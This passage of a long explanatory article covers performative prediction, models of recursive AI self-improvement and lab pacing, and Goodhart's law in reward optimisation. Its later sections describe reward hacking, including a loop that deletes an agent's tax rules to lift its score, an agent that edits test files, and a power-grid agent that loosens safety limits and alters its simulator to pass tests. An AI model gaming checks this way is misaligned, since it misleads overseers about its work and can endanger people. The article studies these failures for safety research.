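| ε = +1.2 | Diverges in one direction | Diverges more slowly | Converges to 3.33 |

So small steps cure oscillation but not self-amplification. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*. Once ε reaches γ/β, gradient descent can miss the stable point on some problems, whatever positive step sizes are used. They also found that, in general, releasing the model after every update worked better when the data responded weakly to it, while making many updates between releases worked better when the data responded strongly.

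With many parameters, the response near the fixed point multiplies a disturbance by a number μ, which may be complex. If the real part of μ is below 1, small enough steps will make the disturbance die out. For the writer and the judge who chased each other in circles, the real part is exactly 1, so no step size settled them.

A penalty's effect also depends on its anchor, the point it pulls towards. A penalty of ½c(θ − θₜ)², which discourages moving away from the previous version, gives the partial step with α = 1/(1 + c). Like any partial step, it can't stop self-amplification, because its anchor moves with the model. The penalty in the table works because its anchor stays at zero.

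### A stable point can be the worst point

Retraining finds the model that best fits the current data, without accounting for how that model will change the data. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's chance of landing heads is 0.6 + 0.2p when the published forecast is p. The stable forecast is 0.75, because publishing it makes the true chance 0.75. A forecast of 0.83 overstates the true chance, which is then 0.77, but has a lower expected squared error (0.183 against 0.188) because it makes the coin more predictable.

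Retraining can even converge to the worst model available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example with loss ½γθ² − βθz and data z = εθ. If β and γ are 1, ε is 0.6, and θ is confined to between −10 and 10, retraining multiplies θ by 0.6 each round, so it converges smoothly to zero. However, on the data it creates, a model θ has a loss of ½θ² − 0.6θ², or −0.1θ², which is −10 at either end of the range and rises to its maximum of 0 at the stable point. The stable point is the worst model whenever ε lies between γ/(2β) and γ/β, where the convergence theorem still applies.

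Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. In this example the bound is 12, but every permitted model is within 10 of zero, so the bound excludes none of them. More damping wouldn't help, because a penalty of 0.5 would only bring the model to the worst point faster.

But stability is much easier to check than optimality. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) points out that retraining once on the data a model brings about shows whether the model is stable. Certifying that it is optimal requires comparing it with every other model, each on the data that model would bring about.

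### Averaging over many versions

In the one-number example, the fixed point is easy to calculate even when retraining moves away from it. With many parameters, finding it becomes hard almost as soon as εβ/γ passes 1. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that the problem is then PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody expects a fast method. They also warn against just adding a penalty until the ratio drops below 1, because this can eliminate the equilibria worth finding.

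Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the problem by using a random mixture of models instead of a single one. They run an online algorithm, which repeatedly chooses a model and observes the resulting data, and make each prediction with a model picked at random from all those it has chosen. They prove that this mixture becomes stable if the algorithm has no regret, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. A mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced. The proof requires no assumption about how the data respond, because no-regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who picks the data after seeing the model.

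The paper's example has no stable model. The outcome is 0 if θ is above ½ and 1 otherwise, so retraining on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining on the whole history gives 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗ and so on, approaching ½, the best model. After t rounds, each new outcome moves the average by only 1/t of the difference between them, so retraining on the whole history takes a partial step that keeps shrinking.

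The bank example gives a reason to doubt Farina and Perdomo's suggestion that their result helps explain why common algorithms prevent runaway feedback. With ε again set to 1.2 and θ confined to between −10 and 10, plain retraining from a start of 0 reaches the upper limit in seven rounds, while averaging over the whole history takes about 160. At the limit the data equal 13 and the best permitted prediction is 10, so the model is stable. It reached that point through runaway growth that stopped only at the limit, whereas a model at −5 would have made no errors.

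### AI research that feeds on itself

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) asks the same question about AI research as a whole, including its people and computers: does one improvement lead to more than one further improvement? The model measures capability x by the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks. One unit of x means that costs have fallen by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Capability grows according to

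dx/dt = r · f(x(t)) · exp(Φ(x(t − τ))).

The baseline pace of research, r, depends on staff, money and computing power. The function f falls as the easy discoveries run out. The exponential is AI's boost to research, which depends on capability τ years ago because a better model takes time before it speeds up work on its successor.

Suppose a laboratory gets slightly ahead of its expected path, by an amount ξ. If v is the current rate of progress, the lead changes as

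dξ/dt = −vσ · ξ(t) + vχa · ξ(t − τ).

The first term shrinks the lead, because being further along makes the next discovery harder. The hardening rate σ is the proportional loss of research productivity per unit of capability. The second term feeds the lead. The recursive gain a is the proportional rise in productivity that a unit of capability could bring, and χ is the fraction of it that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next system. The two terms balance when χa equals σ, so Burtsev defines a reproduction number,

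R = χa/σ.

Leads grow from cycle to cycle when R is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. If AI could raise research productivity by 3% for each 1% of a unit gained, half of that increase survived, and hardening took away 2%, R would be 0.75. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently reached a closely related threshold from an economic model.

Delay made the correcting loops oscillate because the late response opposed an error that had already changed. Here the late response has the same sign as the original lead, so it reinforces it. To check that no oscillation can take over, try solutions of the form e^(λt), which gives

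λ + vσ = vχa · e^(−λτ).

Suppose a mode swings while growing at rate p, so that λ = p + iω. Comparing the magnitudes of the two sides of the equation gives p + vσ < vχa · e^(−pτ). For the smooth mode, the two sides of this inequality are equal. As p rises, the left side rises and the right side falls, so a swinging mode may exist but must grow more slowly than the smooth mode. The smooth mode's growth rate is exactly zero at R = 1, and neither v nor τ affects this threshold.

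They do affect what happens beyond it. When research is very fast, the growth rate approaches ln R/τ. For R = 1.5 and a delay of half a year, that is 0.405/0.5, or 0.81 per year, and a lead doubles in a little over ten months. In this limit each half-year cycle multiplies the lead by 1.5. At a slower pace, solving the equation for λ gives:

| Pace of research, vσ (per year) | Growth rate, half-year delay | Doubling time, half-year delay | Doubling time, one-year delay |
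|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 per year | 15 years | 16 years |
| 1 | 0.29 per year | 2.4 years | 3.3 years |
| 10 | 0.68 per year | 1.0 years | 1.9 years |
| No limit | 0.81 per year | 0.9 years | 1.7 years |

A loop that has only just passed the threshold, or that runs slowly, could therefore look like ordinary progress for years.

Growth may not last, either. In Burtsev's scenarios, research becomes steadily harder as capability approaches a limit, which eventually pushes R back below 1. The scenarios place human-level AI halfway to that limit and superintelligence 80% of the way. Without feedback from AI, they reach human-level AI in 24 years and superintelligence in 96. The 24-year figure was chosen to match surveys of experts.

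| Recursive gain, a | Highest R reached | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21 | 74 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 25 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

These are illustrations, since nobody has measured a, χ or σ. In the second row, the feedback brings superintelligence forward by 22 years even though R never comes near 1 and every lead dies out, so a damped loop can still change a great deal.

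### Laboratories that learn from one another

An improvement at one laboratory often helps another, through published papers, shared software or people changing jobs. Burtsev represents this with a matrix whose entry Kᵢⱼ is the improvement laboratory i gains per cycle from one unit of improvement at laboratory j. The joint reproduction number is the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

Two laboratories might each have R = 0.7, with a transfer of 0.4 in both directions. Alone, either would see its leads die out. But if both gain one unit, each receives 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from the other's. The total of 1.1 is one eigenvalue of the pair, and it is above the threshold. The other eigenvalue is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so if one laboratory gains a unit while the other loses one, the gap between them shrinks to 0.3 of its size. The laboratories can therefore appear to be in a close, orderly race while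 their combined progress accelerates.

Keeping the transfer below 0.3 would bring this pair back under 1, so secrecy can act as a damping mechanism. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a similar reason for redacting much of METR's report on the company's research. According to ETV Bharat, he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster.

The same arithmetic supports the view that no company can do much alone. If one of two laboratories stops, the other is left at 0.7, but if one of three stops, the remaining two are still at 1.1.

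### Pacing as damping

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, the signatories wanted the option of slowing down later, not a pause.

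Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in a 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that the industry must slow down improving its models, partly because recursive self-improvement might exceed companies' ability to control them, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to an earlier proposal for a standards body that would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

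Pacing could mean several things in Burtsev's model, with different effects. Cutting staff, spending or computing power lowers v. Both terms in the equation for a lead contain v, so R stays the same and everything happens more slowly. At R = 1.5, cutting the pace from 1 to 0.1 in the table above lengthens the doubling time from 2.4 years to 15. Cutting it from 10 to 1 lengthens it only from 1.0 to 2.4, because at high speed the delay is already the main limit. Like the small step at ε = +1.2, slower research slows the growth without making the loop stable.

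Supporters of slowing AI development may mainly want more time. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could substantially reduce the risk if laboratories spent it on alignment, interpretability, security and testing (Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* sets out the proposals). Much of the benefit therefore depends on how laboratories use the time. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic devoted 6% of its AI research computing to safety in one week of July.

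Longer development cycles raise τ, also without changing R. If Anthropic's 14-day wait is added to a half-year cycle, then at R = 1.5 the fastest possible growth falls from 0.81 to 0.75 per year, or about 7%. The wait therefore slows growth only slightly, though it may still be worthwhile for the checks it allows.

Human review can change R itself. If reviewers reject some improvements, χ falls. From R = 1.5, they would have to stop just over a third of the gains to bring R below 1. If they approve everything but take longer, they only raise τ. Review can even raise χ, as Burtsev points out, when people evaluate and integrate AI's contributions efficiently. Once reviewers have more work than they can handle, extra output waits in a queue, very little of the next improvement gets through, and R could drop sharply until the company hires more reviewers or lets AI do the reviewing.

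None of Anthropic's published measures directly gives χ, which is how much of an improvement's benefit reaches the next model. The finding that Claude leads 26% of research work only shows who does the work. Infobae reports that the company's live monitors, which look for misbehaviour, blocked about one in 47,000 of its agents' decisions. At that rate, they can hardly be slowing the research.

Competition may undo some of this. Anthropic competes at the frontier partly to set an example that others follow. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that this also induces others to race. In the model, a race raises v everywhere, and also raises R if companies respond by handing more of the work to AI or copying one another faster.

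### One number for capability

In Burtsev's model, if the baseline pace r stays constant, progress speeds up when R exceeds 1 and slows down when it doesn't. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed might therefore seem to show that R is already above 1. According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no strong diminishing returns.

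But r has not stayed constant, because AI companies keep adding computing power. If research had become much harder and extra computing power had made up for it, help from AI could account for most of the doubling even with R well below 1. Telling these cases apart requires an estimate of σ. METR's observation about diminishing returns is relevant to that estimate, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks behind it.

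The threshold also depends on how one measures capability. Suppose the cost of a research task halves every year and r stays constant. On Burtsev's logarithmic scale, progress is steady and R is 1, so a lead neither grows nor shrinks. Measured in tasks per dollar, capability doubles every year, and a lead of one task per dollar becomes two, then four. A nonlinear change of scale therefore moves the threshold, but changing the unit of x does not, because a and σ change in proportion.

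Burtsev defines x as an average over a fixed set of tasks with fixed weights, and calls it a local coordinate, not a universal measure of intelligence. If AI improves quickly at writing code but slowly at choosing what to investigate, the average may rise smoothly while the slower skill increasingly limits the research. The model also assumes that every improvement is real, but an improvement loop can pass on gains that exist only in its evaluator's scores.

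*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses a stricter definition of runaway growth, in which capability I must become infinite in finite time. If dI/dt is at least c·Iᵖ with p above 1, I becomes infinite no later than time I(0)^(1−p)/(c(p − 1)). With c = 0.5, p = 2 and a starting level of 1, that is within two years. If dI/dt is at most c·Iᵖ, with p no greater than 1 and c bounded, I stays finite at all times, so steady exponential growth doesn't count as runaway.

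This definition makes slowing down look more effective. Jafari and colleagues show that power caps, throttles and evaluation gates can rule out infinite growth, while Burtsev's model shows that a slower pace alone does not change R. The results are compatible because a cap can prevent infinite growth and still allow a great deal of amplification below it. Jafari and colleagues suggest estimating p from logged data, as the slope of log dI/dt against log I. Moving the zero of the capability scale changes that slope, even though it does not affect whether growth becomes infinite. They list the choice of metric as a limitation, and it is a serious one for a test meant to certify safety.

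### Ceilings and the stationarity dichotomy

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) distinguishes the two cases by whether the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed. If each round of revision raises quality but quality can never exceed B, the gains add up to at most B minus the starting quality, so they must shrink towards zero. If instead every round raises quality by at least some fixed c above zero, quality grows without limit. The paper calls this the stationarity dichotomy.

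Its main use is for agents whose underlying model never changes. Such an agent may be able to rewrite its whole scaffold, which is the software around the model, including its tools, tests and instructions. For instance, it might write a script that runs each test in isolation, then reuse the script in later rounds to check fixes it couldn't check before. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that such rewrites can extend what the agent can do, but that the frozen model still sets a final ceiling. If so, freezing the model guarantees that improvement eventually levels off, but not that it stays slow and steady until then. Running several agents and keeping the best answer reaches the best agent's ceiling sooner but doesn't raise it.

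Their data are consistent with the levelling off but don't show what causes it. On 55 real software problems, each extra round of revision helped less than the one before. Across 401 development sessions with AI, the amount of code changed also fell from one commit to the next. But it fell in the same way in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so a fixed set of reachable changes may not be the cause.

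In Burtsev's terms, a ceiling is the limit near which σ becomes so large that R falls to zero, and a scaffold rewrite that opens up new possibilities moves that limit further away. R describes whether gains are growing now, whereas the dichotomy fixes only their total, so it allows a hundred tiny gains followed by one enormous one.

Whether improvements die out or grow also depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose an agent passes 50% of its tests, then 75%, then 87.5%. Its gains in pass rate halve each round, and they must eventually shrink because the score can't exceed 100%. But its failure rate also halves each round, so on a logarithmic scale of failures it improves by the same amount each time, with no upper limit. An auditor who saw only the pass rate would conclude that the improvements were dying out.

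The practical advice still holds despite this objection. According to Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, current safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training, so a scaffold that the agent rewrites between assessments might go unexamined. A waiting period tied to new models, like Anthropic's 14 days, has the same gap. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but have not run, an experiment that would show how much the gap matters. It would keep the model fixed, add abilities to the scaffold one at a time, and measure the gain per round and how many tasks the agent can solve at least once in many tries.

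## Why does stronger optimisation of an imperfect measure eventually do harm?

The harder an improvement loop selects for high scores, the more it also selects for errors that inflate them. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the usual wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart had made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975.

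*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that rewrote the instructions of an agent whose job included flagging missing tax clauses. A corrupted label in the evaluation data made one correct warning look like a false alarm. To fix this apparent error, the loop removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions. The agent's score went up, but it became worse at its job. Using the faulty evaluator once would have produced one wrong score, but the loop acted on that score and made a lasting change to the agent's instructions.

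### Four mechanisms

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe four ways in which a proxy can come apart from the goal. For the coding agent that rewrites its own page of instructions, they might look like this:

- Regressional: the proxy contains noise. The agent drafts 16 pages and keeps the one with the highest score. That page is probably good, but it was probably lucky too, so it does less well on later tasks than its score suggested.
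- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together only because something else causes both. In the agent's records, runs with many tests had few bugs, because careful runs produce both. The agent instructs itself to write more tests, adds trivial ones, and has as many bugs as before.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the goal in the usual range but not outside it. Short fixes tend to be better than long ones, so the agent favours shorter and shorter fixes until they only silence the error message.
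- Adversarial: some part of the system actively corrupts the proxy. One redraft tells the agent to find the test files and edit them. Nobody has to intend this, because a search over enough possible pages will include some that cheat.

According to Demski and Garrabrant, the mechanisms appear in roughly this order as optimisation grows: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. The last two are hard to detect under weak optimisation, so a proxy's good record there is poor evidence that it will work under strong optimisation.

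A numerical example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows the extremal mechanism at work. Suppose that 49% of the agent's drafts are good, with a true quality of 0.9, and 49% are mediocre, with a quality of 0.6. The other 2% are hacks, with a quality of 0.4. The evaluator gives the three kinds scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Among ordinary drafts the score is informative, because good drafts beat mediocre ones. If the agent writes n drafts and keeps the top scorer, it ends up with a hack whenever at least one of the n is a hack, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The averages are then:

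| Drafts per round | Chance of choosing a hack | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The agent does best with four drafts. With 19 or more, it would do better to pick one at random, even though its average score is higher than with fewer drafts.

### Why noise alone does no harm

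Write the score as S = G + X, where G is the true goal and X is the error. Suppose that both are normally distributed around zero and independent of each other. Then the expected goal for an option with score s is

E[G | S = s] = s · Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(X)).

If the two variances are equal, the expected goal is half the score. With both variances at 1, the best of 16 drafts has an average score of 2.50 and an average goal value of 1.25. For the best of 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. As the number of drafts grows, the goal falls further short of the score, which will increasingly disappoint anyone who believes the scores, but the goal still rises.

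An error can be large but harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator that adds the same constant to every score. This leaves the ranking correct, and selection uses only the ranking. Other errors can be corrected if their pattern is known. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, the goal has a variance of 1 and the error is always either +10 or −10. Subtracting 10 from the scores near 10 and adding 10 to those near −10 recovers the goal almost exactly.

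*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) works out the case where the error depends on the goal but both are still normal. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the expected goal at score s is s(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). The slope can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers the expected goal by a quarter of a point. But the slope is the same at every score, so a few spot checks on ordinary drafts would show that higher-scoring drafts tend to be worse. When the goal and the error are both normal, a measure that helps under weak selection also helps under strong selection, so a rise followed by a fall requires some other kind of error.

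### Heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values are much more common than in a normal or exponential distribution. Formally, e^(tx)·P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed numbers is very large, usually one of them is enormous, rather than both being fairly large. So if the error is heavy-tailed and the goal is not, an extremely high score nearly always results from an extreme error.

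Suppose an agent accepts only options that score above a threshold, and keeps raising the threshold. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the error in the score is independent of the goal, the result depends on how heavy their tails are. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the average goal value of the accepted options falls back towards what it would be with no selection. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

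El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a case that is easy to calculate. The score is the goal plus an error. The goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The error is always at least 0.01, and it exceeds any larger value x with probability (0.01/x)³. Most errors are tiny, and the correlation between score and goal is 0.9995. For a threshold s of 1.01 or more, an option with goal g passes with a probability proportional to 1/(s − g)³, so the average goal among options that pass is s/(2s − 1).

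| Options accepted | Threshold | Average goal |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.915 | 0.95 |
| Top 1% | 1.005 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1.1 | 0.92 |
| 1 in 2.7 million | 2 | 0.67 |

Beyond that the average sinks back towards 0.50, and all the benefit of selection is gone. For errors of this type, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb: do not accept a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and goal. A correlation of 0.9 then justifies keeping roughly the top half, and 0.99 justifies keeping the top 14%. To select the top 1% safely, the correlation would have to be 0.99995. (In the table, where the rule gives 3%, the actual peak is nearer 1%.)

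Majka and El-Mhamdi distinguish three forms of Goodhart's law. It is benign if the correlation between score and goal disappears among the top options but the goal still climbs to its maximum, as in the independent normal case. It is weak if the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum, as in the table, and strong if the average goal falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" more broadly, for any case where the correlation among the top options turns negative.

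### Errors that depend on the goal

The strong form requires large errors to be concentrated among bad options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang built an example in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but the most extreme errors occur among the worst options. Selecting for higher scores then drives the expected value of the goal towards minus infinity. Checking the evaluator's average accuracy on good and bad options would not reveal the problem.

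Majka and El-Mhamdi give a milder case in which the goal cannot fall below zero and large errors are likely only when the goal is close to zero. Among options that score above a threshold s, the average goal falls in proportion to 1/s^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter error tail. Doubling s divides the average goal by four when b = 3 and by eight when b = 4. A lighter tail therefore does more damage here, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the independent case.

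Errors in a self-improving agent are probably dependent in this way. For example, a page that tells the agent to special-case the test inputs scores much higher than it deserves, because the real work is not done.

It is less clear that the errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They used one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 responses from a chat model, and the scores were close to normally distributed. A search for text that would get a misleadingly high score raised the score only from an average of 0.33 to 2.24. Starling's scores for random strings of text were harder to interpret. Heavy tails therefore don't seem to explain the failures seen in reward models so far. Dependent errors, or inaccurate scores for unfamiliar outputs, are more plausible explanations.

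Optimising an imperfect proxy can also produce patterns other than a single rise and fall in quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports that Khalaf and colleagues identified separate conditions under which quality only improves, declines from the start, or declines and then recovers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a rise, a fall and a second, higher rise in a numerical simulation, but warn that the computation may be unreliable.

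### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Having people judge enough outputs would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of the true goal. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score. They used two methods: picking the answer with the highest proxy score out of n, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself to get higher scores.

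The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted the gain R with two formulas:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, a system loses only 17% of its peak gain at twice the optimal KL divergence, but all of it at four times. Under the second formula, the gain reaches zero at e², or about 7.4, times the optimal KL divergence.

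Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger model did not over-optimise sooner.

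They also compared the curves with the four mechanisms. Independent noise would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but could not make the gold score fall. They attributed the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism, in which optimised answers become less and less like those the proxy was trained on. They did not expect the adversarial mechanism, because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warned that the formulas might fail for stronger models. Today's models are far stronger, so the formulas are a better guide to the shape of over-optimisation than to where the gold score peaks.

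KL divergence is also an awkward measure for setting a safety limit. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n selection to reach the same gold score, so a limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

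### How much data a KL budget requires

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they found no clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget in nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)).

This result comes from a model in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. The gain in average reward is capped by the smaller of two limits. The first comes from how far the system may move from its starting distribution. Shifting a normal distribution by δ standard deviations produces a KL divergence of δ²/2 nats, so if the divergence may not exceed K nats, the average reward can rise by at most σ√(2K). The second comes from the data, because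 M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest. If a fraction p of responses is relevant to any given prompt, the system is choosing among about 2pM candidates, and the best of that many normal draws is only about σ√(2 ln(2pM)) above average.

The experiment used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model. The team sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them off, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Then they took 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, used each proxy to select the best of up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached.

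For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M, so the returns to more data clearly diminish fast. It is less certain that the square root is needed, because log M alone explained 99.0%. With exact labels, √(log M) fitted the two larger proxies significantly better than log M did. When added noise changed a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better (95.4% against 95.1%).

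Aouad and colleagues recommend setting the budget K close to log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Ignoring p, 1,000 comparisons support a budget of about 6.9 nats. Doubling the budget to 13.8 nats takes a million comparisons, and doubling it again takes a trillion. Each doubling roughly squares the number of comparisons needed but raises the achievable gain by only 41%. The experiment tested the height of the peak, not this rule, which comes from the theory.

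In the theory, stronger optimisation eventually stops increasing the true reward but never reduces it. The ideal proxy gives each response its expected true reward given the data, so a response that nobody has compared gets an average score and there is no reason to choose it. Extra optimisation does harm because real reward models sometimes give unfamiliar responses very high scores.

### The catastrophe theorem

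The harm in these experiments is mild, since a chatbot only gives worse answers. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask what happens when the optimiser is extremely capable. In their model, a designer fixes in advance a proxy reward that depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. The agent then learns everything about its environment and carries out the plan with the highest expected proxy reward.

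They compare this agent with two others. The first knows nothing and acts more or less at random, like a robot with an untrained controller that falls over. It is useless but does little damage. The second is as capable as the main agent but maximises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. It does far worse than the first because it rearranges the world in pursuit of something arbitrary. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V, set somewhere between the performance of these two agents.

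In the simplest version of the model, each outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0). To stay above the threshold, the proxy has to contain at least this much information about the true reward:

(1/p) · [V log(V/v) + (1 − V) log((1 − V)/(1 − v))].

Here v is the share of outcomes that are safe, and p is the chance that the agent could bring about any given outcome if it tried. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. It grows with the difficulty of picking out a safe outcome. The factor 1/p is there because any one safe outcome may be impossible to reach, so the proxy has to identify about 1/p of them.

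Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It also edits the simulator to keep passing the tests. The designer could forbid both tricks after thinking of them, but the theorem concerns cases with too many such tricks to list.

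The amount of information this requires depends heavily on the numbers. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, the threshold is 0.5 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits. A comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes for their coding agent, reasoning that a full description of one outcome might take terabytes. But the bound includes only the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which may be far fewer, so their figure holds only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare.

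The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. A second version allows perfect generalisation within clusters of similar outcomes, and p then becomes the chance of reaching a cluster, which could be much higher. Marklund and colleagues argue that it would not be, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a cluster are all equally reachable, which makes the cluster no easier to reach than any one of its members. The theorem also assumes that whether an outcome is reachable is unrelated to whether it is good. Most importantly, it assumes that the proxy never changes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent might escape the result by continuing to ask its designer about unfamiliar outcomes.

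Their other main result is more hopeful. It concerns an agent that chooses among plans at random, with probabilities that balance the proxy reward against the KL divergence from a know-nothing agent's behaviour. However few bits of information are allowed, some proxy with that many bits, at some level of optimisation pressure, lets this limited agent do better than the know-nothing one. An unlimited agent with so little information would be catastrophic, so a middling level of capability beats both extremes. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof shows that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist, but not how to find them.

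*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers cannot know in advance where optimisation starts to do harm, and should therefore set a principled limit on it. The successful forecast from 6 to 10 nats is a partial counterexample, but it worked because the researchers had the gold model and could check the true score as often as they liked, which developers of a general-purpose system cannot do.

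### Why repeated rounds make it worse

Self-improvement adds optimisation pressure every round, while the evaluator may stay the same. For the coding agent that learns from the best of 16 drafts, each further round adds nearly ln 16 nats (about 2.8). By Aouad and colleagues' rule, the evaluator would need 16 times as much data each round as in the round before to keep up. An evaluator trained on 10,000 comparisons would need 41 million after three more rounds.

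Experiments with coding agents are consistent with this. *SpecBench* (2026) includes a study that had agents repeatedly optimise code and checked whether higher scores came with real gains. The rate of reward hacking, in which the score improves but the real task does not, rose from 26.4% at 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% at 100. Across the whole study, hacking affected 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics chips and 46.8% of attempts on a set of algorithm problems.

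Gao and colleagues calculated that renewing the evaluator during optimisation helps. If one long optimisation is split into k equal stages, each with a reward model trained on fresh human feedback, and α and β stay the same throughout, the final gold score rises by βd ln k. This counteracts the loss from the extremal mechanism, but not the loss from noise. They had not tested this, and expected it to fail if the stages became too short.

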